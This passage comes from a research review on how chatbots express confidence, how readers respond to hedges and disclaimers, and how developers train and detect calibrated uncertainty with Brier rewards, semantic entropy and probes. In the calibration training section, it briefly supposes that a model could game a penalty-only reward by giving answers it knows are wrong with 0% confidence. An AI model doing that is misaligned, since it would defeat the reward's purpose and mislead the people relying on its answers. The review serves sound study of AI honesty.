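Matched wording closed roughly a third to two thirds of the gap between the readers' AUC and the models' own. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence. The researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which inflated the results. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error was 0.20, still better than with the usual wording. In a further experiment, 81 people read the usual explanations rewritten to sound either more or less certain, and the same selection method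 gave AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, and matched wording didn't make those answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues explain that people could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to find a better one. Suppose a model gives option A a 40% chance of being right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject learns that A is doubtful, but the other three options average only 20% each, so A is still her best choice. The hedge would be more useful if she could look up the answer or leave the question blank.

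### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source to answer. One group had no AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were right.

One of the groups with AI saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the answers, and a third group saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so participants could not use them to tell which answers were wrong.

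| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges did not. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so this doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better. People shown first-person hedges had less desire to use the system than people shown impersonal ones.

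People's explanations of the hedges suggest why. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed the doubt to the system's limits, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the question was hard or that the system had found conflicting or unreliable information.

Hedges helped even though they were placed at random. In the first-person group, people were right about 76% of the time on hedged answers and 74% of the time on unhedged ones, compared with 64% in the group without hedges. Seeing some hedges therefore seems to have made people more careful with every answer, which helps when half the answers are wrong. People in the first-person group also responded to individual hedges. They reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

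The hedges removed only part of the harm from wrong answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were correct 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. Both groups that saw hedges scored above 33% but still well below 65%.

### The same words can mean different things

Readers are sensitive to small differences in wording. In the rely-or-look-up test by Zhou and colleagues, 4% of participants relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% on those that began "I am certain it's". For "I'm pretty sure it's" the figure was 52%, and for "I'm pretty certain it's" it was 80%, so a model that uses these last two phrases interchangeably will get quite different reactions.

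The effect of a phrase also depends on how the system usually talks. In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with two systems, one that usually sounded certain and one that usually sounded unsure. Both sometimes used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's", and people relied on these phrases significantly less when they came from the system that usually sounded certain. If a developer trained a model to hedge more, its users might therefore start to hear "I believe" as a sign of confidence. Opening with "I'm happy to help!", which has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, also raised reliance slightly, by about 3%.

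The error rate of confidently worded answers also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with examples showing how to add a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, such as those with "It is definitely", were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The Llama models averaged 39% and 49%.

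GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording than when it didn't, while the Llama models were about equally accurate either way. These models date from 2024. GPT-4o added a phrase expressing how sure it was for only 29% of the English questions, so its English results describe a minority of its answers.

The models largely followed the norms of each language. Hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's phrases in Japanese but only about 4% in English. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese readers, because Rathi and colleagues found that readers gave Japanese hedges less weight. The researchers gave a similar rely-or-look-up test to 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, with half the task in English. The Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers significantly more often in Japanese than in English.

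Because the same people judged both languages, differences between individuals can't explain the result. But they also relied more on boosted answers in Japanese, so they may have trusted Japanese answers more in general, not just discounted the hedges. Ignoring a common hedge can also be sensible, because such a hedge does little to show which answers to check.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk that a strongly worded answer is wrong and people rely on it by multiplying the share of these answers that are wrong by the share that people rely on. For GPT-4o, the risk is about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These figures cover only strongly worded answers, which were less common than hedged ones in Japanese, so they don't show that Japanese users accept more wrong answers overall.

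Removing words like "definitely" probably wouldn't solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues report that, in earlier work, people relied on plain statements even more than on statements with such words. *Rel-A.I.* focused on answers that express certainty or doubt because people so rarely override answers that don't.

### Doubt about one answer or about all of them

Most chatbots express doubt mainly through a disclaimer that is the same for every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes". In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a similar disclaimer on 508 people who read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. It warned that the quality of the chatbot's training data was uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

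That result concerns people's overall opinion of a chatbot. A disclaimer could leave that opinion unchanged and still help them find errors. The warning that Nahar and colleagues tested in 2024 improved error detection somewhat.

A longer warning can change people's impressions. In Zhou, Tu and colleagues' *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), all participants read some sample health conversations. For 116 people, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" below the conversations. Another 384 went through a set of cards, each describing one risk of AI with a sample conversation, then rated each card's importance and wrote a short reflection on the set. On a five-point scale, average trust in chatbots for health information was 2.73 with the cards and 3.13 without them. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general AI risks.

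The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference. But people who knew more about AI felt more confident after seeing the cards, while people who get less enjoyment from analytical thinking felt less confident.

The experiment measured how confident people felt about these decisions but didn't test how good the decisions were. Some loss of confidence may be an improvement, because among people who saw only the standard line, those who understood AI less were more confident. The experiment also had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the standard line has any effect.

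A disclaimer leaves people in Ann's position even if everyone reads and believes it. To do better, the model has to express doubt specifically about the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

### Training a model to state its confidence honestly

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to do that, since a grader who checks only the answer ignores any stated confidence. Developers can change this by adding a calibration score to the reward. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome:

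reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a 60% chance of being right, honesty now pays best:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

In general, if the chance of being right is *p* and the stated confidence is *q*, the average reward works out at

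*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model should state its real chance of being right. The reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term of the reward, only the Brier penalty would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and claiming 0% confidence.

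The Brier score also discourages a model from giving every answer the same confidence. On the ten answers from the earlier example, Ann rates every answer 60% and gets an average penalty of 0.24, while Ben's more informative ratings get 0.20. Carla ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but her penalty is 0.36 because she is so overconfident about the wrong ones.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of this kind. Calibration improved without a loss of accuracy, including on types of questions the models had not trained on. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse.

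A model still has to express its numerical confidence in words that readers interpret correctly. *Linguistic calibration* methods train models to choose those words. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues had a model write passages with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A simulated reader then used each passage to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the model received a higher reward when those probabilities were accurate.

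In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model using a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer. The training favored right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. After this training, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers and about as many of its right ones. But a simulated listener that interprets hedges as English speakers do might be a poor guide to how Japanese speakers will react.

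The problem remained in 2026 tests of commercial models. Kalai and colleagues found that the four models they tested still answered too often when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty. Liu and Cohan found that GPT-5's hedges changed meaning between subjects. The developers may not have trained these models for honest confidence, so neither test shows that such training fails.

### The costs of hedging

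A hedge can make people less likely to accept a right answer. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, an impersonal hedge reduced people's accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong. A first-person hedge reduced accuracy from 92% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong.

If those effects held elsewhere, an impersonal hedge would improve accuracy only on answers with more than about a 43% chance of being wrong, and a first-person hedge only on answers with more than about a 26% chance. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, random hedges would lower accuracy on the hedged answers by about 9 percentage points if impersonal and 2 points if first-person. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show that random hedges, which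 helped in the experiment, could do harm with a more accurate model.

Hedges also slow people down. People spent an average of 2.2 minutes on questions with an impersonal hedge and 1.8 minutes on those without one. The extra time is worthwhile when the answer is wrong, but if the model hedges everything, people will spend it on right answers too, or learn to ignore the hedges. A few participants already suspected that the system hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human, which would be a reason to ignore the hedges.

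Users may also prefer a system that sounds confident. First-person hedges made people less willing to use the search engine, and the human graders whose choices trained one reward model slightly disliked hedged text. A company whose chatbot admits more doubt could therefore lose users to a rival whose chatbot sounds more confident. People might object less to hedges if they appeared mainly on wrong answers, though people would probably first have to learn which answers were wrong.

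## Can token probabilities and disagreement between samples reveal the errors?

Software can look for uncertainty that a chatbot's wording doesn't show. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers of the models' explanations did. A program could use these probabilities to flag doubtful answers. It could also ask the model to judge its own answer, or repeat the question and check whether the answers agree.

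### The probability of the answer's words

A language model gives each token (a word or word fragment) a probability that depends on the question and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, which programs usually calculate by adding logarithms:

log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) treats a low token probability as a possible sign of error, because a model that lacks a fact spreads its probability over many possible answers.

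Long answers get low totals even when the model is fairly sure of every word. Three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to 0.51, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 multiply to 0.35. The length-adjusted form corrects for this by taking the average:

average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Averaging ranks the ten-token answer higher, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this adjustment has worked fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification. An average can also hide one doubtful word. If nine tokens in a sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a year, has 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.84. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tried scoring a sentence by its least likely token.

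Neither version separates doubt about a fact from a choice of wording. Suppose a model always names Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, but is equally likely to write "Nouakchott", "It's Nouakchott", "The capital is Nouakchott" or "Mauritania's capital is Nouakchott". Each answer has a probability of 0.25. If the model always phrases a birthday the same way but is equally likely to give any of four dates, each of those answers also has a probability of 0.25, although only the birthday is likely to be wrong.

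Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to write a letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest models at the time were well calibrated on many tests in this format. A version trained with RLHF looked badly overconfident, but flattening all its probabilities by the same amount largely fixed that on three tests. Some of the damage post-training does to calibration may therefore be easy to undo, though Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier training could cause damage this method can't repair.

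### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues used the same trick to score answers to open questions. They showed the model a question and an answer it had written, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability of "A" as its confidence:

P(True) = P("A" | question, proposed answer, "true or false?")

The phrasing of the answer now matters much less, because the score depends on a single letter.

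Without examples, the model usually put P(True) near 50% and was poorly calibrated. After it saw 20 solved examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. It also judged answers more accurately after seeing several of its own attempts at the same question. If the question was who the third president of the United States was, the attempts might be James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Jefferson again. The extra attempts helped less with long answers, such as computer programs and worked solutions to math problems.

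Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are close to the limit of its ability to tell right from wrong, or that it is overconfident about them. If a false answer is plausible enough for a model to generate, the model may also judge it to be correct.

### Asking the same question again

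When a model knows a fact, it should give the same answer each time, but details it makes up are likely to change. Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, written by GPT-3. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then had GPT-3 write 20 more passages about each person, and asked ChatGPT whether each new passage supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is

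score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

where N is the number of new passages and x is 0 if a passage supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if ChatGPT's reply is unclear. If 15 of 20 passages fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.75.

Averaged over whole passages, these scores correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' ratings of inaccuracy, compared with 0.57 for the average token probability. Using four new passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.76. Sampling can substitute for a source, but checking each sentence against the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article did better than either method, at 0.86.

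A version that needs much less computation looks for words that rarely occur in the other passages, and it reached 0.65. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 method, refines this by counting words of nearly the same meaning together, so that a synonym isn't mistaken for an invention. GPT-3 is long obsolete, and so are the exact figures.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues combined repeated sampling with a way to ignore differences in wording. They ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model decides. Their measure, *semantic entropy*, is high when the answers are spread over many meanings:

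semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(c) is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates P(c) by adding the probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples instead, so it needs only the text of the answers, and it works about as well.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is

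−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Other groupings give these values:

| Meanings among ten samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| Groups of 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| One meaning | 0 |

The four ways of saying "Nouakchott" all fall into one group and score 0, while four equally common birthdays score 1.39. Each question gets a single score, which all its sampled answers share. If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the score is 1.03 whether the reader sees an answer from the largest group or the smallest, and whether or not any of the groups is right.

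Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, even a filter with a higher AUC of 0.85 had to discard many correct answers to make errors rare.

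Some false alarms come from how the program groups answers. The researchers asked when BSkyB's digital television service was launched. One sampled answer was 1998, and others were 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged the question, although the answers were consistent.

Comparing samples of longer texts takes more preparation, because a second biography of the same person may cover her career where the first covered her family. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to each question. Disagreement among the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

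### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, semantic entropy is 0, just as it is when the model consistently answers correctly. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well various signals detect such errors. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. In one test all the wrong answers were self-consistent, and in the other they all varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUCs across models and datasets.

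| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to do poorly, because the researchers chose errors that varied little between samples. Its score often fell below 0.5 because some correct answers did vary, which made them look more doubtful than the errors. The results for token probability and P(True) are more informative, because neither method requires repeated answers, yet both also became much weaker.

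Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they repeated the same wrong answer across samples about as often or slightly more often. If commercial models follow the same pattern, comparing samples will catch a smaller share of their errors as they grow.

Combining several scores doesn't necessarily help either. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, argue that no single score works well for every model and subject. Their method compares a new question's scores with those of questions the model answers well. If there are 99 of these and only one has a score at least as high as the new question's, the new question gets a p-value of (1 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.02, for that score. The method flags the question if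 any of its scores is unusual enough, using a stricter cutoff because it tests several scores. This limits false alarms and was more dependable across models than the individual scores. But all the scores they combine measure differences between samples, so ten identical wrong answers would not be flagged.

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly and put a short text before them. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob, who only needed to pass a test, was answering questions from a cleverer student called Alice.

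These introductions made the models get some of the questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as "certain". *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, with more realistic prompts.

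Those percentages cover only errors on questions the model could answer. The high-certainty errors don't seem to be random noise. Of the trivia questions on which a Mistral model made a high-certainty error with at least one of the two introductions, 28% produced one with both, compared with 5% for random sets of its errors. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In the version with the child, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the tuned model's errors had one of at least 0.9.

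### Errors that survive rewording

Simhi and colleagues' models gave the right answer when the question came without the introduction, so asking a question differently can expose some errors that repeating it misses. Kim and colleagues, who argued for reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, tested this on trivia and other factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They asked each question again in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and amounts of randomness, but without adding hints.

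If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If every version produced a wrong answer with no expression of doubt, they called it a "confabulation". If no version produced the right answer but at least one produced an expression of doubt, they counted the question as a case of expressed uncertainty.

The word "confabulation" needs care here, because Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily. So does *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper. The two usages overlap without matching:

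| Error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right and sometimes wrong, as when a model names the target of the drug sotorasib | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, but with different answers, as with Adam Kalai's birthday | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

Semantic entropy can catch the kinds of error in the top two rows but not the kind in the bottom row. Below, an error is called correctable if some rewording corrects it and persistent if none does.

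When the instructions asked only for a short answer, 62% of the errors were correctable, 36% were persistent and 2% counted as expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, persistent errors fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So on most of the questions behind the persistent errors, the models could express doubt at least once when invited to.

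Calling these errors "correctable" is generous, because for the typical one only 17% of the rewordings worked with Gemma and 13% with Llama, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which ones those are. Some successes may also be lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Kim and colleagues treat a single right answer as evidence that the model has access to the knowledge, but that inference is too strong for questions with few plausible answers.

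They then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same questions. They gave the methods only the original wording, not the labels. Across the different kinds of method, detectors flagged questions labeled as expressed uncertainty more readily than confident errors. The table gives average scores for the seven methods that estimate a model's uncertainty. A higher score means that a method rates a hallucination as more likely.

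| Label | Score, doubt not invited | Missed | Score, doubt invited | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 23% | 0.57 | 31% |
| Persistent error | 0.54 | 34% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Correctable error | 0.43 | 36% | 0.42 | 36% |

The invitation changed how the researchers sorted the questions but left the detectors' input the same. Without the invitation, the detectors missed persistent and correctable errors about equally often. When the researchers included it, the persistent group contained only errors that the model made without ever admitting doubt, and the detectors missed half of them.

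The differences are less certain than they look. Miss rates varied between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. The 50% and 23% figures come from groups that made up only 4% and 2% of the errors, respectively.

Kim and colleagues regard the high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure, because they don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination. Many of these flags may be useful to readers, though, since the reply to the original wording may still have been confident and wrong. In that case, the flag would alert them to uncertainty they couldn't see in the reply.

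The distinction between correctable and persistent errors matters more for fixing answers. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the correctable errors they had flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that used outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors, which is still low for methods meant to supply missing facts.

### Reading the model's internal activity

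A *probe* is a small program that tries to predict whether an answer is correct, using the numbers a model computes internally while processing that answer. It has to be trained on answers already marked correct or incorrect. Among the uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested, those using the model's internal activity detected persistent errors best, and those using its wording detected them worst.

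Tan and colleagues also found that probes held up better than other signals on self-consistent errors. The probes' AUC was 0.75 to 0.86 when they were trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. It fell to 0.69 to 0.79 when they were trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse.

Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in a more ambitious test. They used trivia questions to train a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. The training target was the share of correct answers in 30 attempts at each question. On new trivia questions, the predictions had an AUC of 0.86. Without further training, the AUC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.61 for completing stories. Training on all four kinds of task raised the last two to 0.88 and 0.85. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe trained on general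 knowledge will work on legal questions.

A second model can supply information that the original model lacks. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests that asking a different model can expose many errors that asking the same model again can't, although Magnus thought that asking several chatbots was little better than asking one. The reader would still have to work out which model was right.

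Tan and colleagues used this by having a second model read the first one's answer. They trained one probe on each model's internal activity and combined the results:

error score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the second model

λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is set to the value that works best on a separate set of questions. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, the original probe had an AUC of 0.83 on self-consistent errors. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.88, with λ at 0.85. With the larger Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, λ was 1, so the original model's internal activity added nothing. The larger models may have been able to answer more of the questions correctly, in which case the method relies more on their knowledge than on detecting hidden doubt in the original model.

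### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately, while many current models write out long reasoning first. That should make the probability of the final answer less useful. If the reasoning ends with "so the ball costs 10 cents", the answer only has to repeat it, and its tokens will probably have a probability near 1 even though the right answer is 5 cents. Any uncertainty would appear earlier in the reasoning, where many harmless choices of wording also lower token probabilities. Repeated sampling can still reveal it, but only if the model redoes the reasoning each time.

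The direct evidence is limited. In 2022, before developers trained models to reason at length, Kadavath and colleagues included in their tests school math problems that their model worked through in writing. Its predictions of whether it would succeed had an AUC of 0.62 after training on trivia alone and 0.75 after training on several kinds of task. In a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, models made fewer errors when they abstained after two conflicting answers, which suggests that disagreement can still help reveal errors in newer models. But the experiment doesn't show how these signals compare when a model reasons for longer.

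### What the signals cost and who can use them

The signals differ greatly in the extra work they require and the access they need.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Output probabilities | One short query, plus any extra attempts shown to the model |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | 4 to 20 more passages, and a check of every sentence against each |
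| Semantic entropy, simple version | Text only | Ten more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Probe | Internal activity | Little, once someone has trained it |

GPT-3's passages had about eight sentences each, so checking each sentence against 20 samples took about 160 checks per passage. Manakul and colleagues warn that this could be impractical and recommend using a smaller model as a compromise. Semantic entropy needs between 18 and 90 comparisons for ten short answers, depending on how many different meanings they have, because the program may have to test each pair in both directions. For a model that reasons at length, generating the ten extra answers would usually take far more computation than comparing them.

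Anyone who runs an openly available model, such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen, can read its token probabilities and internal activity. Companies with closed models don't release the internal activity, and their decisions about whether to release token probabilities change. OpenAI showed token probabilities for GPT-3 but not for ChatGPT in early 2023. GPT-4's were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but available by the time they published in 2024.

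Another model's probabilities are a poor substitute for those of the model that wrote the text. When Manakul and colleagues used a LLaMA model to score GPT-3's passages, the correlation between average token probability and the annotators' ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.22, partly because LLaMA would have phrased the passages differently. Without access to probabilities, a developer can still pay for repeated samples, and an ordinary user can ask the question again in a new conversation.

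## What happens when these signals are shown to users?

A signal that predicts errors helps a reader only if she can see it and knows what to do about it. A label such as "55% confident" on ChatGPT's answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation would cover the whole answer, so the reader would have to decide whether 55% is low enough to check and then work out which part is wrong. Coloring the doubtful words could point her to the title and the year, but she would have to know what the colors mean and remember that they can be wrong too.

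Several answers shown side by side might give different titles, but the user would have to read them all and notice where they differ. A program could mark contradictions for her, but she would still have to find out which statement was true. A link to a library catalog could settle that, if she opens it and finds the right entry.

Even an accurate confidence score may not change what people do. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. When right and wrong answers had similar scores, people couldn't tell them apart. As with verbal hedges, a reader who learns that an answer is doubtful may not have a better one.

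### Highlighting in AI-written code

Colored words at least show the reader where to look. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python problems, each with a flawed solution by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer saw one solution without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens most likely to need editing. The researchers chose this last set by having other programmers repair the same solutions beforehand and highlighting whatever at least four out of six had changed.

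| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Same tokens left unchanged without highlights | – | 77% | 54% |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the low-probability ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that either kind of highlight made people accept fewer errors. It also can't show whether highlights lead programmers to reject good solutions, because every solution contained a mistake.

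The low-probability highlights often marked code that was correct. A programmer can choose almost any name for a new variable, so each name has a low probability even when nothing is wrong. One participant recalled a highlight on every two or three lines and said "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

The edit highlights drew on mistakes that other people had already found in the same code, an advantage no ordinary product would have. For new code, a product would have to predict edits from records of past ones. It would learn to mark the errors that programmers usually notice and could leave the rest unmarked.

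### Coloring doubtful numbers in search results

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested color-coded measurements on 120 people who used a search tool based on GPT-3. Participants chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to the vehicle's length. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less and in green otherwise. A third group saw the red but not the green.

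On the first two choices, the tool mostly gave correct measurements with high confidence, and all three groups did well. On the third, its first reply often gave the wrong cargo space, with low confidence. The right vehicle was chosen by 26% of people who saw plain text, 58% of those who saw both colors, and 53% of those who saw only red. The colors therefore led people to accept fewer wrong answers, and there was no clear sign that people rejected more right ones.

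People's follow-up searches show how this worked. The counts below cover those who put the whole comparison into their first search.

| | Searched again after a right answer | Searched again after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Colored text | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

With plain text, people were no more likely to search again when the answer was wrong than when it was right. With the colors, they were more than twice as likely to, so the colors restored an error cue. Average ratings of the search experience fell from 4.2 out of 5 to 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both colors, but neither difference was statistically significant.

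The experiment made the colors unusually reliable, though. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one of the third task, so that low confidence would appear mainly on errors. Anyone who searched again on that task was therefore likely to get the right numbers. An ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake or give a wrong number a high probability, which this display would color green. The result shows that people will act on a reliable signal when checking is easy, but the experiment didn't test how they would do with an unreliable one.

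### Several answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave a first answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages and answered again, without looking anything up. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

The table covers people whose first answer differed from the answer given in all or most of the passages they read. It excludes people who read one passage for each country.

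| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to accept the majority answer, by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The groups are small, but this suggests that people became less trusting in general rather than better at telling which answer was true.

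Showing several answers could still help in practice. The researchers set how often the passages disagreed, but a real model's answers tend to disagree more when the model is likely to be wrong, so users would mostly lose trust in the doubtful answers. Showing several answers would not help with errors that the model repeats every time. People in this experiment almost always accepted a wrong answer when all their passages agreed on it.

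A reader who notices a disagreement still has to decide which version to believe. Some participants chose the passage that matched what they already believed or the answer that appeared twice. Others chose the one that seemed more logical or more fluent, though wrong answers can also seem logical and fluent.

Disagreement may also make people read more carefully. Lee and colleagues found that people understood the text better when two passages disagreed, after adjusting for differences such as how many passages were right. They found no significant effect with three disagreeing passages. They used only one question, so two passages may not be the best number for other subjects.

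### Explanations, contradictions and sources

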